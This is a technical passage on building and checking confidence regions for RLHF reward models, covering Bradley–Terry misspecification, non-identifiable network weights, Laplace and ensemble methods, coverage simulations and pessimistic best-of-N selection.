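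The coefficients are also hard to interpret as reliability because Liu, Lu and Sun describe annotators' traits as independent of the prompts and responses, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. If replies on those topics differ in quality by more than the features capture, older people's choices will look more consistent even if the people are no more reliable. The trait coefficients need at least the correction Kirk and colleagues used in that analysis, which was to cluster standard errors by individual. The same clustering would show how much the errors in the reward differences grow.

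### What the ellipsoid surrounds when Bradley–Terry is false

A single reliability factor cannot describe people who value different things. The Bradley–Terry model can be false for a population even if it is true for every member. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the first of two responses are 3 for half of the annotators and −1 for the other half, so that 61% choose it overall. Doubling the feature difference changes the log-odds to 6 and −2, and the overall share falls to 56%, although a linear reward head would predict a rise.

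When no θ reproduces the true probabilities, the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges under the usual conditions. Let q be the true probability that annotators prefer the first response in a pair. The estimate converges to the vector θ* that satisfies

E[(q − σ(θ*·z))z] = 0,

where the expectation is over the pairs that we sample. This θ* is the pseudo-true parameter. It gives the best approximation within the model, measured by expected log-likelihood. A region based on the sandwich covariance contains θ* in about 95% of large samples. If we treat the pairs as fixed, the region tends to be somewhat too large, because (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² includes the model's error as well as the noise in the label.

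The pseudo-true parameter depends on which pairs we sample. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for the case where each response has its own free reward and both responses in a pair come from the same distribution. The best-fitting rewards match each response's average win rate against that distribution. If they don't match every individual preference probability, some other distribution over the same responses gives different reward gaps.

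They also give an example in which three people each have a consistent ranking, but the group does not. From best to worst, one person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. If we ask one of the three at random, response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each with probability 2/3. No set of rewards can represent this cycle.

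Suppose that a language model generates two of the responses four times as often as the remaining one. Two-thirds of the pairs with different responses will then involve the two frequent ones. The fitted rewards, scaled to sum to zero, depend on which two these are:

| Frequent responses | Reward of 1 | Reward of 2 | Reward of 3 | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally frequent | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
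| 1 and 2 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | 3 |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row, but any of the three responses can come out best, and more data do not help. With 10,000 comparisons that mostly involve responses 1 and 2, the 95% interval for their reward gap is about 0.41 to 0.50. This interval describes sampling error around a gap that would be zero if all the responses appeared equally often.

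We can detect the problem by comparing predicted and observed shares for particular kinds of pairs. The fitted rewards predict that response 3 beats response 1 in 44% of comparisons, but the observed share is close to 67%. With nearly 1,700 such comparisons, chance cannot explain the difference. Comparing the ordinary standard error with the sandwich one would not reveal the problem, because both are about 0.023 here. For a linear reward head, we can compare predicted and observed shares within groups of pairs with similar feature differences, or within groups of annotators.

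Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. This model can represent the cycle, but it has no reward parameters to draw an ellipsoid around.

### Defining the target without Bradley–Terry

A different reply is to keep a vector of scores but define it directly in terms of preference probabilities. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* for leaderboards, where the aim is to rank K language models rather than to score individual responses. Let μ(x) contain the probabilities that people prefer each model's response to each other model's response on prompt x. The target is

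E[F(μ(x))],

averaged over prompts, for a function F that the analyst chooses. One choice is the Borda score, a model's average probability of beating the others. Another converts the probabilities to log-odds and finds the scores whose differences fit them best by least squares. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, this recovers the usual scores. If it is false, the scores still have a definition that does not depend on how often we compared each pair. In the three-response cycle, both functions rate all the responses equally under every sampling scheme in the table.

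The obvious estimate fits a machine-learning model μ̂ to the labels and averages F(μ̂(x)) over the prompts. Errors in μ̂ then carry over into the scores. Frauen and colleagues add a correction for each observed label, equal to

(1/π) J (y − μ̂),

where y is the label, π is the probability that we collected it, and J is the derivative of F with respect to that preference probability. The factor 1/π gives more weight to rarely collected pairs, and J is large for probabilities that affect the scores strongly. With this correction, moderate errors in μ̂ have little effect on the scores in large samples.

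Each prompt i then contributes a vector φᵢ, which is F(μ̂(xᵢ)) plus the corrections for that prompt, minus the estimated scores. If Σ̂ is the average of φᵢφᵢᵀ, ŝ the vector of estimated scores and n the number of prompts, the 95% confidence region is

n(ŝ − s)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(ŝ − s) ≤ χ²(K).

The Borda scores of binary preferences have a fixed sum, as do the least-squares scores, so Σ̂ has a zero eigenvalue in both cases. We therefore have to leave out one model's score and use K − 1 degrees of freedom.

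In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, Frauen and colleagues computed intervals that should cover all the scores together 95% of the time. The corrected intervals did so 85% to 97% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for uncorrected intervals. Among the corrected intervals, those for the least-squares version of the Bradley–Terry scores had the lowest coverage, at 85% to 90%. An estimator that assumed the Bradley–Terry model was more accurate when the model was true, but the estimator that did not assume it became more accurate as the data departed from the model.

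The method assumes that the prompts, with their labels, are independent draws, so annotators who judge many prompts cause the same problem as before. Whether we collected a label may depend on the prompt but, given the prompt, must not depend on the preference. Every pair of models also needs a positive chance of selection on every kind of prompt, and the estimates become unstable when some of those chances are small. The choice of F can also change the ranking. Frauen and colleagues applied three functions to 32,980 prompts and 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and got somewhat different rankings.

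A reward model scores an unlimited set of responses, so we cannot list its targets in this way. But we can apply the same idea by choosing a reference distribution of pairs and defining θ* as the best fit under it. To estimate this θ*, we weight each comparison by its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability of entering the dataset, and include the weights in both Â and the score terms of the sandwich. In the cyclic example, giving the three kinds of pairs equal total weight brings all the estimated rewards close to zero. The reference distribution can include only pairs that had some chance of being sampled, and the ellipsoid applies only to the best fit under that distribution.

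## Reward models whose features are trained

Developers usually train the network beneath the head as well, so the features φ depend on the same labels as θ. Let ω be all the trained weights, including those in the head. Linearising the reward at the estimate ω̂ replaces each comparison's feature difference z with a gradient difference, g = ∇r(x,y₁) − ∇r(x,y₂), and the information matrix becomes Σp̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)gᵢgᵢᵀ. The formulas for a linear head still apply formally, but this matrix is normally singular, and training often ends at a point that isn't the maximum.

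### Weights that can change without changing the reward

Suppose the reward gap of a pair is a·b·z, where a is a weight in the network and b is a weight in the head. If annotators choose the first response in 300 of 400 pairs with z = 1, the data determine only the product ab, which we estimate as log 3 = 1.10. The weights a = b = 1.05 fit as well as a = 4 and b = 0.27. At a = b = 1.05, the information matrix has an eigenvalue of 165 in the direction (1,1) and an eigenvalue of zero in the direction (1,−1). *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) studies a small model built from products like ab.

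The weights that fit equally well lie on a hyperbola, but the Wald region is a straight strip along a tangent to it. The strip includes (2.10, 0), which implies that annotators choose at random, and excludes (4, 0.27), which fits perfectly. More data would narrow the strip, but it would still be straight.

Larger networks have many such symmetries. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so we can multiply its incoming weights and bias by any positive α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the reward. We can also reorder the units within a layer, so a layer of ten units has 3.6 million equivalent versions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out both transformations. According to *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023), the scaling symmetry makes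 the information singular at every parameter value, while reordering does so only at special points, such as where two units have identical weights. Elsewhere, the reordered copies are separate points, and an ellipsoid around one of them does not account for the others.

In many language models, the last normalisation layer multiplies each feature by a trainable gain, and the head then multiplies the result by θⱼ. If we train both, doubling the gain and halving θⱼ leaves the reward unchanged. With 4,096 features, this scaling symmetry gives the likelihood at least 4,096 flat directions and makes the size of every head weight arbitrary.

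The singularity arises even in a network with one unit. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) compares logistic regression, σ(α + βx), with a one-unit network, γ + δσ(α + βx). The information matrix of logistic regression is invertible as long as x varies. The network's is singular if δ = 0, because α and β then have no effect, and if β = 0, because the output is then constant and γ and δ both only shift it.

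Reward differences do not have this problem, because moving along a symmetry changes no reward, so the gradient difference of any pair has no component in that direction. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) recommends treating equivalent parameter vectors as a single point. For a reward model, in practice, this means choosing q reward differences, putting their gradient differences in the rows of a matrix R, and computing the covariance RÎ⁺Rᵀ, where Î⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the information matrix. If none of the q differences is undetermined or redundant, their joint region is an ordinary ellipsoid with q degrees of freedom. In the example, the standard error of the reward gap is 0.115 for every a and b on the hyperbola.

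### Training that stops early

The derivation of the Wald region assumes that the score is zero at the estimate. This may not hold for reward models, which are often trained on each comparison only once. The likelihood may also have no maximum, because a large network can fit every label (a case of separation), and training is then stopped early on purpose.

*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) proves that if the gradient of the penalised loss is not zero where training stopped, that point is not a minimum of the linearised model's loss either. An ellipsoid centred there is in the wrong place even if the linear approximation is perfect.

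We can measure how far training stopped from the maximum of the penalised log-likelihood. Let U be the gradient of that function at the stopping point, and let M be the information matrix plus the penalty's curvature. Then UᵀM⁻¹U is the squared length of the next Newton step, in the same units as the chi-squared cutoff. If this squared length is a sizeable fraction of the cutoff, we should train for longer or refit the linearised model by iterated weighted least squares.

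### What a last-layer ellipsoid omits

The easiest approach is to train everything, freeze the network and compute the ellipsoid for the head as if the features had always been fixed, but this ignores the error in the features. The accuracy–length data show how much that error can matter. Suppose the network learns a single feature, accuracy + w × length, and the head multiplies it by θ. The reward gap is then θ(z₁ + wz₂), which is the earlier two-weight model in new coordinates. The estimates are θ̂ = 0.752 and ŵ = 0.461.

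| Quantity | Standard error, both parameters estimated | Standard error, w treated as known |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.235 | 0.079 |
| Reward gap when the more accurate response is longer | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Reward gap when the more accurate response is shorter | 0.456 | 0.042 |

The last-layer standard error is right for the kind of pair that makes up 400 of the 420 comparisons, but it is less than a tenth of what it should be for the other kind, because almost all the information about w comes from those other 20 comparisons. A last-layer ellipsoid can therefore seem accurate on typical pairs while greatly understating the uncertainty on unusual ones.

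Splitting the data is a partial remedy. We train the network on some of the comparisons, freeze it, and fit the head to the rest, with no annotator appearing in both parts. The features then don't depend on the second set of labels, so a sandwich region has its usual large-sample coverage for the best head on those features. The region doesn't account for error in the features themselves.

### Laplace approximations

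Most attempts to include the network's uncertainty are Bayesian. A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior distribution of the weights with a normal distribution centred at the posterior's peak, with covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature there. For a linear head with independent normal priors, this gives the Wald ellipsoid with a ridge penalty of λ. Last-layer Laplace applies the approximation only to the head and has the defect shown in the table above.

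In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) estimated uncertainty for weights deeper in the network by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This common fine-tuning method freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀, adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. They trained a reward model this way, applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights, and computed the variance of a reward as ∇rᵀΣ∇r, where Σ is the approximate posterior covariance. The frozen weights contribute no uncertainty. The adapters also have their own flat directions, since (BC)(C⁻¹A) equals BA for any invertible C. At rank 16, each adapted matrix has 256 such directions, and only the prior keeps the covariance finite along them.

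One reason to use the linearised formula is that the alternative, drawing weights from the normal distribution and running the network with each draw, can fit badly. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) notes that this sampling method is known to underfit severely, while linearised prediction is not. In the product example with λ = 0.1, draws centred at a = b = 1.05 have a variance of 10 along (1,−1). They leave the hyperbola, and their average reward gap is about −3.9, while the linearised gap stays at 1.10.

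Yang and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained a 70-million-parameter model on the labels. A language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When the small model picked the best of very many responses, its picks became worse by the large model's standard. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from each score, a form of pessimistic choice, helped considerably. This shows that the variances are larger where the small model is wrong, at least on this task, but not that they are the right size, because the multiple could be set freely.

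### Very wide networks

A theorem in Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), *Neural Dueling Bandits*, comes closest to an ellipsoid with a guarantee. It relies on the fact that a sufficiently wide network hardly moves from its random initial weights ω₀ during training. Reward gaps are then almost linear in ω − ω₀, with the gradient differences at ω₀ as fixed features, and the argument for a linear head goes through. For a network with m units per layer, let

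V = Σgᵢgᵢᵀ/m + λκI,

where κ is again the largest value of 1/σ′. With probability at least 95%, the error in the estimated reward gap of every candidate pair is at most

√(gᵀV⁻¹g/m) × [κ√(d̃ + 2 log 20) + B√(λκ) + 1] + 2ε.

Here B bounds the complexity of the true reward function. The effective dimension d̃ is the log-determinant of a matrix built from all the candidate pairs. It replaces the number of weights because using that number would make the bound useless. The result concerns only reward differences, which is appropriate when the weights are not identifiable.

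The last term, ε, is the error from treating the network as linear. It equals C m^(−1/6) √(log m) L³ (t/λ)^(4/3) for a network of width m and depth L and t comparisons, where the constant C is unspecified. If C and λ are 1, a two-layer network with 1,000 comparisons needs a width above 10⁴⁰ before ε drops below 0.1. The guarantee also covers only networks whose features stay fixed during training, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them.

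In their experiments, Verma and colleagues used networks of width 50, recomputed the gradients during training, and set the multiplier of the uncertainty term to 1. The theorem requires a multiplier of at least 7.9 for rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 1. Their algorithms found good options faster than linear algorithms when the true reward was nonlinear, but these experiments don't test the ellipsoid.

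### Kalman filtering in a subspace

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a full covariance matrix, but only for 200 directions in weight space. They train the network briefly on eight comparisons, save 200 weight vectors along the way, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which those vectors vary. They then write the weights as ω = ω₀ + Au, where ω₀ is the last saved vector, the columns of A are the directions, and u has 200 entries.

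An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates the estimate of u and its covariance P after every label. Let g now be the gradient of the reward gap with respect to u, and h = p̂(1 − p̂)g the gradient of the predicted probability. For a 0/1 label y, the update is

K = Ph/(hᵀPh + 0.07), u ← u + K(y − p̂), P ← P − KhᵀP.

A surprising label moves the estimate, and every label shrinks P along one direction. The filter is fast because it doesn't reprocess old comparisons.

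The filter uses the constant 0.07 as the variance of the label, which should be p(1 − p). Each comparison therefore adds p̂(1 − p̂)/0.07 times the correct information, a factor of 3.6 for an evenly matched pair and 0.14 at p̂ = 0.99. Zhou and Biyik describe the label as a vector with one entry per option, which would count it twice and double both factors. They chose the constant to allow for mistaken labels, and report that performance is sensitive to it. The filter also assigns no uncertainty outside the 200 directions, although the network has more than 4,000 weights. Sixty labels can inform at most 60 of the 200 directions, so in the rest P reflects the prior and a little added noise.

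The experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, such as running robots and mazes, with synthetic labels, roughly 5–15% of which were wrong. Over 60 queries chosen for their expected information, the filter predicted held-out preferences better than a five-network ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation (p < 0.001 for each). Its lead over Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer was not significant (p = 0.064), and neither was its gain from choosing queries instead of drawing them at random (p = 0.077). The filter took 12 minutes, against 355 for Laplace and 780 for Monte Carlo. Zhou and Biyik measured calibration on one task with three random seeds, and the filter ranked first of the five methods by one metric and second by another. With labels from crowdworkers, no method predicted well. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size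 of modern language models.

### Ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty without computing curvature. We train several reward models that differ in their random initial weights, the order of the data or the comparisons they see, and use the spread of their rewards as the estimate. The ensemble can capture nonlinearity that an ellipsoid misses, and it covers uncertainty in the features if we retrain them for each member.

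The spread of an ensemble measures different things depending on what we vary between its members. Without separation, the likelihood for a linear head has a single maximum, so members that differ only in their random seed all converge to the same θ̂ and show no uncertainty, however few comparisons there are. Deep networks trained from different seeds do differ, but their spread reflects variation between training runs on one set of labels. To imitate new labels, we have to resample the comparisons, by annotator if the labels are dependent, and this has the same problems with many parameters as the bootstrap.

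We also can't turn an ensemble into an ellipsoid for the weights. Two members may compute the same function with their units in a different order, so averaging or comparing their weights is meaningless. We can still use the spread of reward differences across members, but the estimate is rough when there are few. With five members, the standard deviation has a relative error of about 35%.

Ensembles can still do better than a simplified curvature approximation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two on a robot-control model with 550 million parameters, for which a full Laplace approximation was intractable. The uncertainties from a two-model ensemble tracked task success much better than those from last-layer Laplace, and the ensemble took less time to train than the five hours per checkpoint that Laplace needed. However, the Laplace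 version used only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, so it ignored all correlations between parameters.

### RewardUQ's comparison

The broadest comparison for language reward models is *RewardUQ*, which tests four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on frozen features
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- dropout, which switches off random features in 20 different ways, in a language model trained directly on the preferences
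- a linear head with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

Training started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. The training datasets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000), and all the models were trained for a single pass. They were evaluated on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons.

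Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval is r ± βu. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let T and F be the shares of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF the shares that are also confident. The ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

This score rewards confidence when the model is right and penalises it when the model is wrong, but it can favour having no uncertainty. A model that is right 80% of the time, and is confident in half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its incorrect ones, scores 0.37. Shrinking every interval to zero width makes the model always confident and raises its score to 0.40.

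Two calibration errors guard against this. The first is the usual expected calibration error, which groups pairs by predicted probability and averages the gap between predicted and observed shares. The second applies to the bounds and counts only violations, such as an average upper bound below the observed share, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would give an error of zero. *RewardUQ* considers only training settings with errors below 0.05 and 0.01 respectively, then ranks them by score.

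The linear head had the highest score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback. Initialisation and model size mattered most. Both frozen-feature methods did much better when they started from a Skywork model, and did worse than the adapter and dropout methods when all started from plain Qwen3. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 for predictions and below 0.04 for bounds, but the error for bounds spiked for the ensemble of small heads at 32 billion parameters.

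None of these intervals has a stated coverage. The multiplier β was 2 for the small-head ensemble and dropout and 0.5 for the linear head, whose covariance also uses the unweighted shortcut. Where the penalty is negligible, the linear head's interval for a single reward extends at most a quarter of a Wald standard error on either side, which would cover the true value about 20% of the time. The printed formulas also put a penalty of λ on the average loss when fitting the head, but add only λ to the summed curvature. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, they give a standard error of 10 in a direction the comparisons do not determine, whereas the penalty used in the fit implies 0.04. The ranking may still show which models have larger uncertainties where they are more likely to be wrong, since that depends mostly on the relative sizes of the uncertainties.

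### Why calibration doesn't test coverage

Calibration compares the predictions of a single fit with new labels, but coverage is a property of repeated fits.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, give a simple example. Suppose y = ax plus noise, and we have a perfect 95% interval for a. Multiplying this interval by x gives an interval for the true value at each test point. If the interval for a contains the true a, every test point's interval contains its true value, and otherwise none does. The share of test points covered is therefore 0% or 100%, not 95%, and using more test points gives no more information than using one.

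Real test sets contain only labels, not the true values, and a model can be well calibrated on labels even if its weights are very wrong. In the accuracy–length example, weights of (1.20, −0.10) imply that annotators dislike length, while weights of (0.30, 0.80) imply that they like it. If θ̂ = (0.752, 0.347) were the truth, both would pass the threshold of 0.05, with an expected calibration error of about 0.01 on test pairs with the same mix as the training data, because they would mispredict only the 5% of pairs in which accuracy and length conflict.

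### A simulation that does test it

To measure coverage, we need to know the truth, so we have to generate the labels ourselves. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend simulated data for this reason, and because it lets us check each point separately instead of averaging intervals that are too wide with others that are too narrow. For a reward model, the procedure is:

1. Choose a true parameter vector, such as the fitted one, and compute the true reward gaps for the actual pairs of responses. If there are many parameters, shrink the fitted gaps first, because they are probably inflated.
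2. Draw a new label for every pair from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. To study dependence, give each simulated annotator their own deviation from the common reward, and count coverage of the pseudo-true parameters.
3. Repeat the entire fit, including feature training, early stopping and the choice of settings, and compute the region.
4. Record whether the region contains the truth. For a linear head with fixed features, that means θ. If the features are trained, use a fixed list of reward differences, because the weights themselves are not identifiable.
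5. Repeat many times and report the share of successes. Count a fit that fails to produce a region as a failure, or report it separately.

The accuracy–length example is small enough to calculate exactly how often each interval contains the true reward gap. If the fitted values are true, annotators choose the more accurate response 60% of the time when it is shorter. The last-layer interval for the reward gap in that comparison is so narrow that it contains the true gap only when exactly 12 of the 20 simulated labels favour the more accurate response, which happens in 18% of datasets. The interval that also allows for error in w contains the true gap when 8 to 16 labels favour that response, which happens in 96% of datasets.

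The obstacle to checking coverage by repeated simulation is the amount of computation it takes. An estimated coverage near 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and 2.2 with 100, which is still small enough to detect a region that actually covers 80%. Recording the lowest confidence level at which each region would have contained the true parameters gives more information per run, since these levels should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if coverage is correct. *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) develops a Bayesian analysis for simulations that take too much computation to run thousands of times, with a posterior distribution for the whole curve of actual against nominal coverage.

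Good coverage in a simulation applies only to the true reward function we chose. Coverage can be good for moderate reward gaps and poor for large ones, so it is worth repeating the simulation with the true gaps doubled. We should also generate some labels from a larger network than the one we fit. Otherwise we are assuming that the fitted network can represent people's preferences, and a confidence region that ignores errors in the features may look better than it is.

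## Using the region to compare responses and choose new comparisons

We rarely want the parameters of a reward model for their own sake. We want to know whether one response is better than another, which response to return, or which pairs annotators should label next. All of these depend on the variance of an estimated reward difference,

Var(θ̂·z) ≈ zᵀΣz,

where Σ is the estimated covariance of θ̂. This is Î⁻¹ if the labels are independent and the Bradley–Terry model holds, and the sandwich covariance otherwise.

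### Intervals for one reward difference

A 95% interval for a single difference is θ̂·z ± 1.96√(zᵀΣz). In the accuracy–length example, a response with features (2,2) and another with features (1,1) differ by z = (1,1). The estimated difference in reward is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.115, so the interval runs from 0.87 to 1.33.

The errors in the two rewards are correlated because both rewards are computed from the same θ̂. If θ̂ overstates θ₁ + θ₂ by 0.1, the first reward is 0.2 too high and the second 0.1 too high, so their difference is only 0.1 too high. The variance of the difference is therefore the sum of the two rewards' variances minus twice their covariance. The rewards have standard errors of 0.231 and 0.115, and combining these as if the errors were independent gives 0.258, more than twice the correct figure.

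| Features of the two responses | Correct standard error | Variances added | Standard errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) and (1,1) | 0.115 | 0.258 | 0.346 |
| (12,12) and (11,11) | 0.115 | 1.88 | 2.66 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0.456 | 0.333 | 0.471 |

The second row adds 10 to every feature, which doesn't change any comparison but makes the summed variance about 50 times larger. In the third row, adding variances underestimates the standard error because the estimated weights on accuracy and length are negatively correlated. A nominal 95% interval based on that standard error would cover the true difference only about 85% of the time.

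Liu, Lu and Sun test whether two answers differ in reward by adding the variances of the two estimated rewards. They argue that the answers are independent because different language models wrote them. But once the answers are given, their features are fixed, and the only random quantity is θ̂, which both estimated rewards share. For dependent answers, they suggest adding the standard errors, as in the last column. This sum is never smaller than the standard error of the difference, but the exact formula uses the same covariance matrix and is just as easy to compute.

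They applied the test to the answers that two older chat models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Dolly-v2-7B, gave to 805 prompts. For a pair of film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference was −1.138 to 1.183, so they recorded a tie. For two Bloody Mary recipes with estimated rewards of 1.445 and −0.101, it was 0.384 to 2.708, a win for Zephyr. The two intervals are almost equally wide (2.321 and 2.324) although the texts have little in common, possibly because most of the variance comes from something all the responses share. That shared part would cancel out of a correct interval.

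Zephyr's win rate was 50.373% with ties counted as half a win, so it had only six more wins than losses. Liu, Lu and Sun present this result as an illustration of the method, not a ranking of the models. Correct intervals could turn many of the ties into wins or losses.

### One difference or many at once

The multiplier 1.96 is right for a single difference chosen before seeing the labels. It has to be larger if we want all the intervals in a set to be correct together. The Scheffé multiplier, √χ²(d), makes the intervals hold for every possible difference at once, and it is 46.4 for the 2,048 features that Liu, Lu and Sun used. The standard error for the two recipes was 0.59 by their formula, so the simultaneous interval would extend 27 points either side of the estimated difference of 1.5.

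If we can list the differences in advance, the Bonferroni correction is far less severe:

| Differences that the intervals must cover together | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One | 1.96 |
| 805, one for each prompt | 4.0 |
| 8,128, all the pairs among 128 responses to one prompt | 4.5 |
| 6.5 million, all such pairs for 805 prompts | 5.8 |
| Every possible difference, with 2,048 parameters | 46.4 |

The last multiplier has to cover the worst direction, z = Î(θ̂ − θ), in which the estimated reward difference is typically wrong by about √2,048 ≈ 45 standard errors. If we choose a pair of responses in advance, their feature difference is very unlikely to be close to that direction.

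The Bonferroni correction requires that the list of responses not depend on the labels. This condition holds if a language model generated the candidates without access to the reward model. It fails if we trained the language model to maximise the estimated reward, because training favours responses whose rewards θ̂ overestimates. The ellipsoid's intervals remain valid for those responses, but its multiplier is so large that nearly every comparison is inconclusive. As a compromise, we can fit a second reward head to fresh labels and use it to evaluate the trained model's responses. The list is then fixed before we see the new labels, as the Bonferroni correction requires.

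### Choosing by the lower bound

When we pick the response with the highest estimated reward, we tend to pick one whose reward we have overestimated. If 128 responses were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the highest estimate would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. The problem is worse when some responses have much larger errors than others.

Suppose annotators compared response A with a reference response 1,000 times and preferred A 730 times. A's estimated reward relative to the reference is 0.99. They also compared each of 20 other responses with the reference only three times, and all 20 are in truth as good as the reference. Each has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three comparisons, so there is a 93% chance that at least one does. With Firth's penalty, a response with three wins has an estimated reward of 1.95. Choosing it over A loses about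 1 point of true reward, and more comparisons of A would not prevent this.

To choose pessimistically, we instead pick the response with the highest lower confidence bound. This bound is 0.85 for A and −1.5 for the lucky response, which has a standard error of 1.75, so we choose A. The normal approximation is poor with three labels, but an exact binomial interval for the lucky response also includes zero.

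Zhu and colleagues derive this rule from the confidence ellipsoid. For each choice, they find the parameter vector in the ellipsoid that gives it the lowest reward, and then make the choice for which this lowest reward is highest. If h is a response's feature vector minus that of a reference, and the ellipsoid has multiplier c, the lowest reward is

L = θ̂·h − c√(hᵀΣh).

To prove the guarantee, suppose that the true reward of every candidate is within c standard errors of its estimate. The chosen response's true reward is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best response's lower bound because we choose the response with the highest one. The best response's lower bound is at most 2c standard errors below its true reward. The loss is therefore at most 2c times the standard error of the best response, however poorly the data cover the others. If we instead choose the response with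 the highest estimate, the loss can also depend on the standard error of the response we pick, which may be very large.

This is why, in the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, pessimistic choice improves with more data, but choosing the response with the highest estimated reward does not become reliable. They also prove that, for a given level of coverage of the best responses, no rule can improve on the worst-case rate of pessimistic choice by more than a constant factor.

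Pessimism can lead us to reject the best response if annotators rarely compared it. If one of the 20 responses had been much better than A, we would still have chosen A.

The result also depends on the reference. Zhu and colleagues note that subtracting the same reference from every response does not change the policy, which is true if we choose by the estimate. Under the pessimistic rule, it can change the choice. Consider two candidates in the accuracy–length example, one with features (1,1) and a shorter, more accurate one with features (2,0):

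| Reference | Lower bound for (1,1) | Lower bound for (2,0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.87 | 0.58 | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | 0 | −0.49 | (1,1) |
| (2,0) | −1.30 | 0 | (2,0) |

The data don't establish which candidate is better, so we select whichever one is the reference. A sensible reference is therefore the response we would return without the reward model. We then replace it only if the lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

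### A best-of-N test

Liu, Lu and Sun tested pessimistic choice with the reward model that they had fitted to PRISM. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. They selected one of N answers by its estimated reward or by its lower bound, and scored the selected answer with a larger reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. The average scores were:

| N | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound | Gain from pessimism |
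|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 2.7 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 5.5 |

Three more versions were tested, which penalise an answer for being short or for departing from the reference policy. With these included, pessimism was ahead in 17 of 20 comparisons. The comparisons reuse the same prompts, so they are not independent, and the results have no standard errors.

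The gains from pessimism are small compared with the drop in score from selecting among more answers. Between N = 40 and N = 128, the score fell by 50.5 points when answers were chosen by the estimate and by 50.1 when they were chosen by the lower bound, so pessimism prevented almost none of the decline. Penalising an answer's Wasserstein distance from the reference policy helped much more, raising the score at N = 40 from 294.7 to 358.8 without any use of uncertainty.

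The gains may be small partly because all the candidates came from one language model answering the same prompt. If their standard errors are similar, subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each reward hardly changes the ranking. Liu, Lu and Sun also use the lower bound for each reward without a reference, so uncertainty that all the candidates share can affect the choice.

Their theoretical guarantee needs a multiplier large enough to cover the whole parameter vector. With 2,048 parameters that is about 46, and the penalty would dominate the choice. Their two example intervals imply a standard error of about 0.42 for each reward. A response with a standard error of 0.46 would lose 1.9 points more than one with 0.42, which is larger than the estimated difference between the two cocktail recipes. The proof above only requires the bounds to hold for the actual candidates. If the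 candidates do not depend on the labels, a multiplier of 4 to 6 is enough.

### Uncertainty in policy training

Reinforcement learning searches more widely than best-of-N sampling, so it can exploit more of the reward model's errors. In 2024, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* introduced AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last-layer features and trains the policy against unfavourable rewards that are plausible given that uncertainty. The policies improved in a human-assisted evaluation on dialogue and summarisation data.

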